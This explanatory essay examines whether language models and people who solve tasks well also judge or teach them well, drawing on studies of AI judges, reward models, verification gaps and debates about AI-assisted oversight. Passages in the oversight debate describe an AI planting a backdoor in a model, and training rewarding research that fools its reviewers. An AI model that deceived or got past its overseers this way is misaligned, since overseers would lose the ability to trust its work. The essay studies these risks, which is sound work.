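# Does being good at a task make a person or an AI good at supervising or teaching it?

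## Doing, judging, correcting and teaching: what the question asks

Doing a task well and supervising it well are different abilities, though the same person often has both. Schools look for mathematics teachers among people who know mathematics. Companies promote strong engineers to lead other engineers, and AI developers use capable language models to grade, correct and train other models. All three rely to some degree on the idea that skill at the work brings skill at supervision. Education researchers have examined that idea in human teachers since the 1980s, and machine-learning researchers now test it in AI systems. However, supervision covers several jobs, and a person may do one well and another badly.

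A school problem about sandwiches is enough to tell these jobs apart. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for AI tutors, uses the example of Margaret, who is making sandwiches on mini croissants for a committee of 24 people. Each person will have two sandwiches, and the bakery sells 12 mini croissants for $8. How much will Margaret spend on croissants? She needs 48, or four dozen, so the answer is $32. The student in the example correctly works out that there are 48 sandwiches but assumes that each needs two croissants, so the student buys eight dozen and answers $64.

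### Five abilities

Helping this student draws on five abilities. Solving the problem means arriving at $32. Judging the solution means saying that $64 is wrong, which a person can do by solving the problem and comparing the two answers. Locating and explaining the error takes more than that, because the student's arithmetic is all correct and rechecking it won't reveal the mistake. The reader has to notice that nothing in the problem justifies the step from 48 to 96.

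Choosing a hint requires guessing what this student will do with it. Telling the student that the answer is $32 ends the exercise, while asking how many croissants go into one sandwich sends the student back to the assumption that caused the error. People who know a subject well can be poor at such guesses because they often fail to see what novices will find difficult, which researchers call the expert blind spot. What the student should practise next depends on why the student doubled the number. A student who read carelessly needs practice at reading problems, but one who doubles whenever a 2 appears needs pairs of similar-looking problems where doubling is right in only one.

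Macina and colleagues tested several models on the exchange. Given a short prompt to respond as an experienced and caring teacher, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, praised the student's work and confirmed the $64. The same model solved 90% of the benchmark's grade-school problems, so weak arithmetic is an unlikely explanation. Given a longer prompt that described good tutoring, it asked the student to explain the final cost calculation. That reply was better, although the student had made no mistake in that step. A human teacher in the same example wrote out nearly the whole calculation and left the student only the last multiplication. One exchange cannot measure anybody's ability, but this one shows how a model that solves such problems well can still respond poorly to a student's work.

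Ball, Thames and Phelps (2008), in *Content Knowledge for Teaching*, separated the same jobs in human classrooms. Their example is 307 − 168 = 139. One child writes 261, having taken the smaller digit from the larger in every column. Another writes 169, having borrowed from the hundreds and carried the 1 straight to the ones. Anyone who can do the subtraction can see that both answers are wrong. Working out what each child did is harder, and a teacher must do it quickly, while the class waits. The teacher then has to choose the next examples, deciding, for instance, whether to start with subtractions that need no borrowing and when to bring in zeros. Ball and colleagues conclude that being able to do the procedure is "necessary, but not sufficient, for teaching it". Their evidence, from close analysis of lessons, shows that the tasks make different demands, but not how often someone who meets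 one demand fails another.

### Four claims about what carries over

A solver is a person or model that produces an answer to a task. A judge decides whether someone's work is right, or how good it is. People who claim that competence carries over from solving to judging or teaching may mean any of four things.

- Solving ability may be necessary for supervising, so that nobody can supervise work they could not do. A judge who reliably caught wrong answers to problems beyond their own reach would refute this.
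- Solving ability may be sufficient, so that whoever can do the work can also supervise it. Every solver who misjudges an answer to a problem they can solve counts against this.
- Solving ability may correlate with supervising ability across people or models. This allows for many exceptions, and the cause may lie elsewhere, for example in a model's size or a person's years of practice.
- Training someone to solve problems may cause their supervising to improve. The direct test is to train on solving alone and measure supervision before and after.

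Different decisions depend on different claims. A developer who must choose one of ten models as a judge, knowing only how well each does the task, needs only a correlation between doing the task well and judging it well. To let that judge work unchecked, the developer needs skill at the task to be almost always enough for good judging. A developer who spends a training budget on problem solving, hoping to improve supervision, needs gains in the first to cause gains in the second.

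Skill at solving problems can correlate with skill at judging solutions without guaranteeing it. In the invented example below, four solvers each attempt 100 word problems, then judge whether one student's solution to each problem is right.

| Solver | Problems solved | Correct verdicts on student solutions | Wrong verdicts on problems the solver had solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 12 |
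| B | 60 | 68 | 15 |
| C | 80 | 76 | 16 |
| D | 95 | 84 | 14 |

Among the four solvers in the table, those who solved more problems also gave more correct verdicts. But solving a problem did not guarantee a correct verdict on it, for any of the four. Even D gave the wrong verdict on 14 of the 95 problems that D had solved. Whether a solver must be able to solve a problem to judge it is hard to test, because correct verdicts can also come from guessing. A gave correct verdicts on 32 of the 60 problems that A could not solve, and tossing a coin would have produced about 30.

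Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, found this pattern in real models. They showed each model a question with two candidate answers and asked which was better. Models that solved more questions also chose correctly more often. But on questions a model could solve, it still chose the wrong answer between 14.9% and 35.2% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, accuracy rose to around 95% for every model. They traced part of the problem to models solving questions less well when the prompt asks for a verdict instead of an answer.

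In their next experiment, which bears on the causal claim, Sun and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to solve each question before comparing the two answers. Half the reward was for a good solution and half for a correct verdict. Average judging accuracy on four benchmarks rose from about 67% to 72.7%. They report that the rate of misjudgement on solvable questions fell by 16.2%, compared with 6.9% when they rewarded the verdict alone. Rewarding the solving therefore seems to have improved the judging. But the model did the solving as part of the judging task, so the experiment does not show how much training on solving alone would improve judging.

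Averages across models can hide differences between questions. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes a way to look for the correlation between answering and judging one question at a time. For each question, its method records whether the judge can answer it, whether the judge classifies another model's answer correctly, and whether that answer was right. The last item is a useful control because most answers to easy questions are right, so a judge that approves nearly everything will look competent on them.

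### How a language model answers, learns and judges

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After "24 × 2 =", for example, a competent model gives "48" a high probability. Software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In *Lecture 1* of a course on training such models, Lambert describes the answer as a completion that grows one step at a time. Training changes the probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters.

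Whether a language model writes "$32" as an answer, "incorrect" under a student's work, or a hint, it is continuing a text. The tasks differ in the text that comes before and in how much the model has been trained on texts of that kind. One model can therefore serve as solver, judge and tutor, but with very uneven results.

Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more probable. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of adding up the prime numbers below 20. A program extracts the final number from the model's text and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For computer code, tests run the model's function on known inputs and check the outputs.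 Training samples several answers to each of many questions, shifts the model's parameters towards the correct answers and repeats, sometimes reusing the same questions hundreds or thousands of times. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, were the first models to use the method successfully at scale, and the rest of the industry soon adopted it.

This procedure rewards only the final answer. In the problem about Margaret's croissants, any text that ends in $32 earns the full reward, even if it contains two errors that cancel out. The score doesn't depend on what the model would write about a student's answer of $64, so if this training also makes the model a better judge or tutor, the improvement is a side effect.

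Many outputs have no answer key, and nobody can write a simple program that recognises a good hint. In such cases, developers often train a reward model, usually a language model altered to return a single number for a question and a reply. They train it on pairs of replies in which someone has marked one as better. If the two replies score r₁ and r₂, the standard formula puts the probability that a person prefers the first at 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded preferences as closely as possible. Lambert describes the reward model as a stand-in for human preferences, and developers can then use its scores as the reward when they train another model.

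Macina and colleagues built a reward model for teaching and used it to score replies to the croissant student. A reply that confirmed the $64 scored −4.25, the human teacher's near-complete calculation scored −1.91, and a question about how many croissants each sandwich requires scored 7.66. On 482 test pairs, the model ranked an expert teacher's reply above a novice's 84% of the time. But a reward model is itself a judge, and it makes mistakes. This one gave 7.47 to a reply that asked why the student had multiplied 24 by 2, a step the student got right.

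Developers can also prompt an ordinary large language model (LLM) to act as the judge, which is usually called LLM-as-a-judge. The prompt contains instructions, the question, the work to assess and a fixed form for the verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives three common formats: a score from 1 to 10 for one answer, a choice between two answers, and a grade against a reference answer. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt of the second kind, which instructs the model to write a short explanation before its verdict and to disregard the order and length of the answers. For the croissant student, the instruction can be a simple yes-or-no question about whether the solution is incorrect. The format affects how much solving ability the judge needs. With a reference answer of $32 in the prompt, the judge only has to compare two numbers. Without one, it must reach a verdict some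 other way, most obviously by solving the problem.

Verification is judging work as either correct or incorrect. A judge can err by rejecting correct work or by accepting incorrect work. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) give the example of a judge that rejects the statement that the capital of France is Paris, or accepts the statement that it is London. A judge's true acceptance rate is the share of correct work it accepts, and its false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect work it accepts.

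Overall accuracy can hide the difference. Suppose that 90 of 100 student solutions are right. A judge that approves all of them is 90% accurate but has a false acceptance rate of 100%. A stricter judge that approves 80 of the right solutions and only one of the wrong ones is 89% accurate but far more useful for keeping errors out. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by comparing a judge with a policy of always giving the more likely verdict. They add that the choice of wrong answers affects how hard the judging is, since "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

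### Why the question matters for AI

A judge's false acceptances do more harm when its verdicts feed into training, and AI systems already do much of that judging. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists ranking and scoring other models' outputs among the uses of model judges, along with labelling data and filtering out bad examples. According to Lambert, many developers have begun to use prompted judges in place of reward models to create preference data. Davidson and colleagues observe that language models increasingly produce the content that trains the next generation, so a later model may learn a wrong answer that a judge accepted. Plans for supervising stronger systems also rely on AI. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes frontier models as already contributing to the development of their successors, and raises the possibility that models could help make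 their own behaviour match what people intend. Anthropic has since had its model Claude train other models on its own to reduce failures such as deception. Some researchers would extend this arrangement into recursive oversight, in which trusted AI systems help supervise more capable ones, which then help supervise the next.

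## Why checking can be easier than doing, and when it is not

Using AI to supervise AI would be much easier if checking an answer always took less ability than producing one. For some problems it clearly does. Computer scientists have a precise account of which ones, but it covers fewer tasks than people often assume.

### Problems with quick checks

Solving a Sudoku can take much longer than checking the solution. The player fills in a 9-by-9 grid so that every row, column and 3-by-3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Checking a filled grid means looking over these 27 groups and confirming that the printed clues are unchanged, which takes the same few minutes however hard the puzzle was. A puzzle with 30 clues has 51 empty cells, and there are 9⁵¹, or about 5 × 10⁴⁸, ways to fill them. Good methods rule out nearly all of these early, and a computer solves an ordinary Sudoku in a moment.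 On larger grids, though, solving time grows far faster than checking time under every known method.

Factorisation is also easier to check than to do. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, but someone who starts from 8,051 and tries each prime in turn will fail 22 times before reaching 83. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives an example with two primes of 1,000 digits each. A computer can check the proposed factors in a split second, but finding them from their product is practically impossible, and much of the internet's encryption depends on that difference.

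Complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, gives these examples a general form. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. If the question is whether a Sudoku has a solution, the filled grid is the certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program that can solve a problem in polynomial time can confirm a "yes" without a certificate. Nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P. Most computer scientists expect not, which would mean that some problems can be checked quickly but not solved quickly. Davidson and colleagues call solving "provably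 harder" than checking for many problems, but nobody has proved this for problems like Sudoku.

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic (2026) published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C". Checking a proposed combination takes one pass through the list, while trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis said that every method would need at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed c above zero. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that many results about the hardness of other problems had assumed the hypothesis and lost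 that support. Solving may still be much harder than checking. For example, a method that took 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis, but with 10,000 variables it would still need 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰.

### Claims without a short certificate

The checker's advantage depends on having a certificate, meaning evidence that is short and quick to check. If someone claims that a Sudoku has no solution, there is no completed grid to inspect, and the obvious way to check the claim is to repeat the search. For large puzzles of this kind, no known form of evidence always meets both conditions.

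Claims that a solution is the best possible have the same difficulty. Adding up 50 distances will confirm that a proposed round trip through 50 towns is 1,900 kilometres long. But the claim that no route is shorter is about all the other routes, and there are about 3 × 10⁶² of them. A manager can therefore check in a minute that a route is under 2,000 kilometres, but may have to trust whoever claims it is the shortest.

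Outside mathematics, work often comes without a certificate. The AI researcher Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, often take about as much work to check as to do.

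### Can people delegate research to AI and check the results?

Several AI researchers have nonetheless based plans on the view that evaluation is generally easier than generation. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, proposed that AI should eventually do most of the research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), while people concentrate on evaluating that research. Most of Leike's supporting examples come from outside computer science: spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, shoppers compare phones they could not build, and companies assess employees in a small fraction of the time the employees' work takes.

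Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them, and because committees can agree to accept a paper whose main result is wrong.

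The same essay gives exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising that encrypted data contains one. Leike also expected deliberately deceptive work to be harder to evaluate than honest work. A malicious system could plant a backdoor (a hidden flaw that someone can exploit later) in a model by controlling only the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it. If reviewers are afraid to run a suspicious program, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

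Leike's remedy is to help the evaluator. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes a model that points out possible bugs in a large program written by another model. It is much easier for a person to confirm that a reported bug is real than to find it. Leike calls easier evaluation a common theme of scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise AI, in another talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

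In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people who cite NP have already restricted themselves to problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe the wider pattern in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. When a task has many acceptable answers, the solver can pick an easy one, but the judge has to assess any answer submitted. They compare this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge may still be hard to trace.

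Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, replied that a supervisor can refuse the hard cases. If the job is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall and a worker delivers one of 6.000001 inches, the supervisor can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Similarly, a supervisor can send back any program that does not obviously halt. This is a good answer to the halting example because it requires the solver to produce work that is easy to check as well as correct. Christiano based his own case for the principle on everyday delegation. Reviewing papers is easier than writing them, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

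Wentworth answered that reviewing is easier only because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

Christiano and Wentworth came closest to the central disagreement when they discussed software security. A defender has to search a whole program for a flaw that an attacker could have hidden anywhere in it. Christiano, like Leike, proposed having another AI find the flaw and a person confirm it. He asked for examples of flaws that stay hard to confirm even once pointed out. Wentworth replied that a lack of known examples is weak evidence, since people would rarely notice the cases that had fooled them, and suggested looking at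 contests for obscure code. Christiano had looked at entries to one such contest, for programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and judged that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone explained them. Another participant asked how confirming a series of bugs could ever establish that no more remained. This objection seems right, for the same reason that it is hard to check that a Sudoku has no solution: pointing to a flaw proves that a program has one, but there is usually no short proof that it has none.

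Training may add to the problem. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a discussion of an earlier essay by Leike, objected that training AI to produce research that reviewers approve of also rewards research that fools them. The reply was that nobody knows how serious this would be for alignment research.

Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), using household goods as the example. Wentworth claimed that most of them have avoidable flaws that buyers miss because they don't know what to look for. A badly placed screen, for instance, causes a sore neck hours later, and the owner may never connect the two. Wentworth expected research delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way. One reader objected that noticing a refrigerator's flaws is still easier than building a better refrigerator.

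That objection is correct, but it doesn't settle whether people can safely delegate. Leike and Christiano compare how hard it is to check work with how hard it is to do it, while Wentworth asks whether the check is good enough. A shopper who buys a mediocre refrigerator is still far better off than one who has to build their own. But Wentworth argues that a single property of an AI system could be both necessary for human survival and hard to verify, and then it would not be enough for checking to be easier than doing. The examples about phones and football give little reason to trust a judge when one wrong approval could be disastrous.

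### Making a task easier to check

How easy a task is to check also depends on what people have prepared in advance. Wei observes that an answer key makes it trivial to check final answers to competition mathematics, and that a thorough set of tests does the same for many programming problems. Preparation helps less when there are many right answers. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, for example, a checker with a list of famous ones can confirm the names on it but has to look up any others.

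Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training AI. In such a task, people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track the quality of the solutions, and they can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. One example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons. Google's AlphaEvolve system improved on this problem by generating candidates and measuring them. Wei concludes from such cases that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify, and calls this the "verifier's law".

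As evidence, Wei notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of them are easy to verify. But Wei also says that benchmarks without most of the properties that make checking easy would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. The benchmark results therefore support the claim that easy checking helps training, but they are weaker evidence of how far AI can get without it.

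### Answers that a model can recognise but not produce

A model's generation-verification gap is the difference between how well it judges answers to a task and how well it produces them. Davidson and colleagues divide these gaps into three kinds. A factual gap is like the difference between picking a name from a list and remembering it unaided. A computational gap occurs on problems such as Sudoku, where checking a solution takes less work than finding one. In an aesthetic gap, a judge recognises quality that they could not produce, as readers of Shakespeare do, and there is no agreed answer to test their judgement against. The argument from complexity theory applies only to computational gaps, so any advantage in judging facts or prose needs a different explanation.

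To study how models come to recognize facts they cannot recall, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, on ten paraphrases of each fact. They then used questions that were not in the training text to test whether the models could name the cure, confirm it when it was suggested, and reject a false alternative. The models consistently learned to recognize facts before they could recall them. For a time, they could tell true statements from false ones at well above chance while recalling almost nothing. Further training usually closed this gap, although it persisted throughout in one small model. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

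Later training affected recall and recognition differently. When the researchers trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher. When they trained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. A model in that state answers correctly but approves an outdated answer from someone else, so it judges worse than it answers. Larger commercial models from OpenAI and Google showed a similar progression on real basketball scores and share prices. They could neither recall nor recognise many older values, could recognise some later ones, and could do both for the most recent. The researchers could not control those models' training data, so these results are only suggestive.

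There is a theorem about how much the ability to check answers to computational problems can differ from the ability to solve them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied judges that score an answer by how much training has raised its probability. If a model gave an answer probability p₀ before training and p₁ afterwards, the score is β × ln(p₁/p₀), where β is a positive constant.

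If a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer to some problem, and training makes every correct answer ten times as probable while leaving the wrong ones almost unchanged, the model will still succeed only about once in 100 million attempts. But it can judge these answers perfectly if it scores each one by β times the natural log of the factor by which training changed its probability. Every correct answer then scores about 2.3β higher than every wrong one, since ln 10 is about 2.3. Razin and colleagues proved more generally that a model can score all correct answers above all wrong ones by a margin δ even though its chance of writing a correct answer has grown by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). The theorem shows that such a judge can exist, but not that ordinary training will produce one.

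One experiment tested a model on the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Checking a route only requires confirming that each step follows an existing link, but no known method finds such routes quickly in every large network. The researchers trained a model with one billion parameters on pairs of routes, one valid and one invalid. On new networks, it scored the valid route higher 99.3% of the time. Yet it never generated a valid route, even for the networks in its training data.

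This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can supervise work they could not do, but it comes from a favourable case. The model only had to choose between two routes, and every training pair came with a correct label, which is easy to supply when a short program can check a route. Nobody has a program that can check a research proposal or an essay in this way.

### Judging without an answer key

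On ordinary exam questions, models that judge without an answer key show much less of an advantage. Chandak and colleagues gave models of up to 32 billion parameters the same questions in three forms. In the multiple-choice form, the model picked from all the options. In the verification form, it saw each option separately and had to accept the right one and reject every other. In the generation form, it saw only the question. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark.

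Multiple choice was by far the easiest. Verification and generation scores were close, and the smaller models did worse at verification. On the mathematics questions, one 7-billion-parameter model scored about 50% at verification and 52% at generation. A single wrong verdict fails the whole question, so with ten options per question, a judge that was right 95% of the time on each option, independently, would pass only about 60% of questions. The scores show that these models could seldom sort right answers from wrong ones without any mistake, but their individual verdicts may have been considerably better than the scores suggest.

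The high multiple-choice scores are also a poor measure of how well a model can judge answers. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, and it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would give 10%. Wrong options evidently differ from right ones in ways unrelated to the question.

Giving the judge a reference answer made its grading much more accurate. The researchers measured agreement with the true grades on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. On the mathematics questions, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference answer, well above DeepSeek-V3's score without it. On two other benchmarks, where people graded the answers, more than 80% of the errors that strong judges made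 without a reference answer were wrong answers accepted as right. All these tests concern only the final answer, which can be right even when the reasoning behind it is flawed.

### Can models write the answer key?

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models are much worse at listing correct answers than at judging them, which matters if developers have models write the answer keys that make judging so much easier. In one experiment, a model saw 15 English words and a rule, such as containing a double letter. It either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fitted. The researchers scored both tasks with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model includes wrong items or leaves out right ones. In one model family, the smallest model scored 0.60 for judging and 0.26 for listing. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.77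 and 0.48.

The models understood the rules but had trouble producing a complete list in one pass. This weakness disappears if the model can work through a clear rule word by word. When three of the models wrote a short program to apply the rule instead of listing the words, they scored 0.98 or higher. Letting a model reason before it answered also helped. GPT-5.1's listing score rose from 0.67 to 0.98, level with its judging score.

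Tests for computer programs are harder to write, because what a program should do can rarely be reduced to one rule. Models in the same family judged whether a program was correct with F1 between 0.74 and 0.90. But the sets of tests they wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs, while rejecting 94% to 98% of the wrong ones. Reasoning helped less reliably here. It raised the F1 of Claude Opus 4.8's tests from 0.65 to 0.86, which was still below the model's F1 when judging programs, and it did not improve GPT-5.1's tests.

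Most of the faulty tests paired a sensible input with the wrong output. Chen and colleagues repaired many of them by running a program already known to be correct and copying its outputs into the tests. For one model, this raised the share of test sets that accepted the correct program from 21% to 69%, and the repaired sets still caught about 95% of wrong programs. The repair works only when someone already has a correct program.

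## Do better solvers judge answers better?

On average, language models that solve more problems also tell right answers from wrong ones more often, even without an answer key. But solving ability helps a judge much more on some problems than on others, and even good judges miss many of the mistakes that strong solvers make. Strong models also gain little from checking their own answers, which is a problem for any plan to improve a model by having it filter its own work.

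### Fifteen models as solvers and judges

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models as both solvers and judges. Fourteen were open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. All are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the patterns matter more than the exact scores. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks: eight in mathematics, one in college-level knowledge, and three in reasoning about passages of text, formal logic and graduate-level science. Every problem had a known answer, which the researchers used for scoring but did not show to the judges.

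Each model attempted each problem 64 times. A model's share of right answers measured its solving ability, and the average share across models measured how easy the problem was. For every problem, each judge then read eight answers from every solver, four right and four wrong where possible. It wrote out its reasoning and ended with a verdict of correct or incorrect. The main score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of right answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A judge that guesses, or approves everything, scores 50%.

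Across all the problems, balanced accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the judge's own solving ability, though less regularly on the reasoning benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues found three patterns when they separated the problems by difficulty.

- On medium problems, which the models solved on 40% to 50% of attempts, the straight line held. The correlation between solving and judging was above 0.9, where 1 would be perfect.
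- On easy problems, with success rates of 80% to 90%, judging improved with solving only up to a point. Among models that solved more than about 90% of these problems, solving scores were nearly equal but judging scores varied widely.
- On hard problems, with success rates of 10% to 30%, extra solving ability soon stopped helping. In mathematics, balanced accuracy rose among the weakest judges and then stalled at about 65%. In the other two subjects it hardly rose at all.

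The pattern on easy problems is evidence against the claim that anyone who can solve a problem can also judge answers to it. Nearly all the stronger models could solve these problems, so something other than solving ability must explain why some were better judges than others. Zhou and colleagues suggest that one factor is the ability to notice subtle mistakes in another model's reasoning. On hard problems, even the best models often failed, so their own solutions were a poor guide to whether another solution was right.

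Judges seem to rely on their own solutions. In the cases that Zhou and colleagues examined, judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. This explains why judges accepted right answers more reliably as problems got easier. To test the explanation, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1 mini, check a large sample of GPT-4o's verdicts for mistakes in GPT-4o's own solutions. It found such mistakes in 39.1% of the verdicts that rejected right answers to hard problems. Faulty solving is therefore a large cause of these wrongful rejections, though most of them had another cause or contained a mistake that GPT-4.1 mini missed.

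Difficulty had no consistent effect on how often judges rejected wrong answers. One likely reason is that a judge can reject a wrong answer by luck. If the solver answers 12 and the judge wrongly works out 15, the judge will still correctly reject 12. But if both make the same mistake, the judge will accept the wrong answer. On hard reasoning problems, the judges scored below 50%, worse than guessing, as they would if they and the solvers were drawn to the same wrong option.

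### Why strong solvers' mistakes are harder to catch

Judges caught far fewer wrong answers when the solver was stronger. Zhou and colleagues compared solvers only on problems that every one of them had got wrong at least once, so that strong solvers would not face a harder set of problems than weak ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly every judge showed the same trend in all three subjects. Judges had much less trouble with right answers, and most accepted over 70% of them from any solver.

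In one example, Paul and Jesse each choose one of the first six prime numbers (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the problem asks for the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both choose 2 (probability 1/36) or both choose odd primes (25/36), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama 3.1 8B listed the cases correctly, but then added in the odd sums and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B, as the judge, identified the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and rejected the answer.

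GPT-4o made a different mistake on the same problem. Early on, it stated that both numbers must be odd, which ignores the case 2 + 2, but its later steps followed correctly from that claim. Qwen2.5-72B checked and agreed with each step, then accepted the answer. It had just solved this problem while judging Llama's work, but this time it followed GPT-4o's reasoning instead of producing its own.

Zhou and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 mini again to check 98,782 wrong solutions for obvious faults: contradictions, mistakes in basic arithmetic or facts, and failure to reach an answer. Stronger solvers' wrong solutions were less likely to have any of these faults. Their errors are more often like GPT-4o's, with one false step near the start and a tidy argument built on it. Two versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before answering, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, also had more trouble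 detecting strong solvers' errors, although they were better at rejecting wrong answers to easy problems than to hard ones.

Testing a judge on weak solvers' work will therefore overstate how well it can supervise strong ones. For the same reason, a judge can help a weak solver more than a strong one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma 2 27B beat the 9-billion-parameter version by 10.3 percentage points. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. Across whole subjects, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker solver and a stronger one.

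Zhou and colleagues compared a strong judge, GPT-4o, with a weak one, Qwen2.5-7B, on answers from solvers at three levels of strength. Using the stronger judge helped least on the hardest problems and on answers from the strongest solvers, where good judging was most needed. In those cases, both judges improved results by about the same amount, usually 10 percentage points or less.

### Measuring what a judge adds

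Two equally accurate judges can differ greatly in how useful they are. Suppose a solver gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right. The first judge accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. The second, stricter judge accepts 44 right answers and 10 wrong ones. A verdict is correct if it accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, so the first judge gives 54 + 20 correct verdicts and the second gives 44 + 30. Both are 74% accurate.

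| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 54 | 44 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 10 |
| Accuracy of verdicts | 74% | 74% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 73.0% | 81.5% |
| Improvement on the solver's 60% | 13 points | 21 points |

The last row is the verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all the solver's answers that are right. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to estimate how much a solver would improve if it kept producing answers until the judge accepted one. The stricter judge has the larger gain, but it accepts only 54 answers in 100, compared with the other judge's 74, so the solver needs more attempts. The stricter judge would be a bad choice if each attempt were expensive or if the solver could make only one attempt.

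Lu and colleagues tested whether verifier gain predicts real improvement by pairing 12 solvers with 12 judges and allowing each solver up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with larger verifier gains improved more, and verifier gain predicted improvement more closely with ten attempts than with three.

However, verifier gain can exaggerate the improvement because it pools answers from different problems. For example, a solver might attempt two problems 20 times each, getting the first right every time and the second right only twice. If a judge accepts every right answer and half the wrong ones, it accepts 22 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so the share of right answers rises from 55% to 71%. But a user needs one answer to each problem. Accuracy on the first problem stays at 100%, and accuracy on the second rises from 10% to 18%, so the average rises only from 55% to 59%. Verifier gain is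 therefore better for comparing judges than for predicting the accuracy a user will get.

### Checking one's own work

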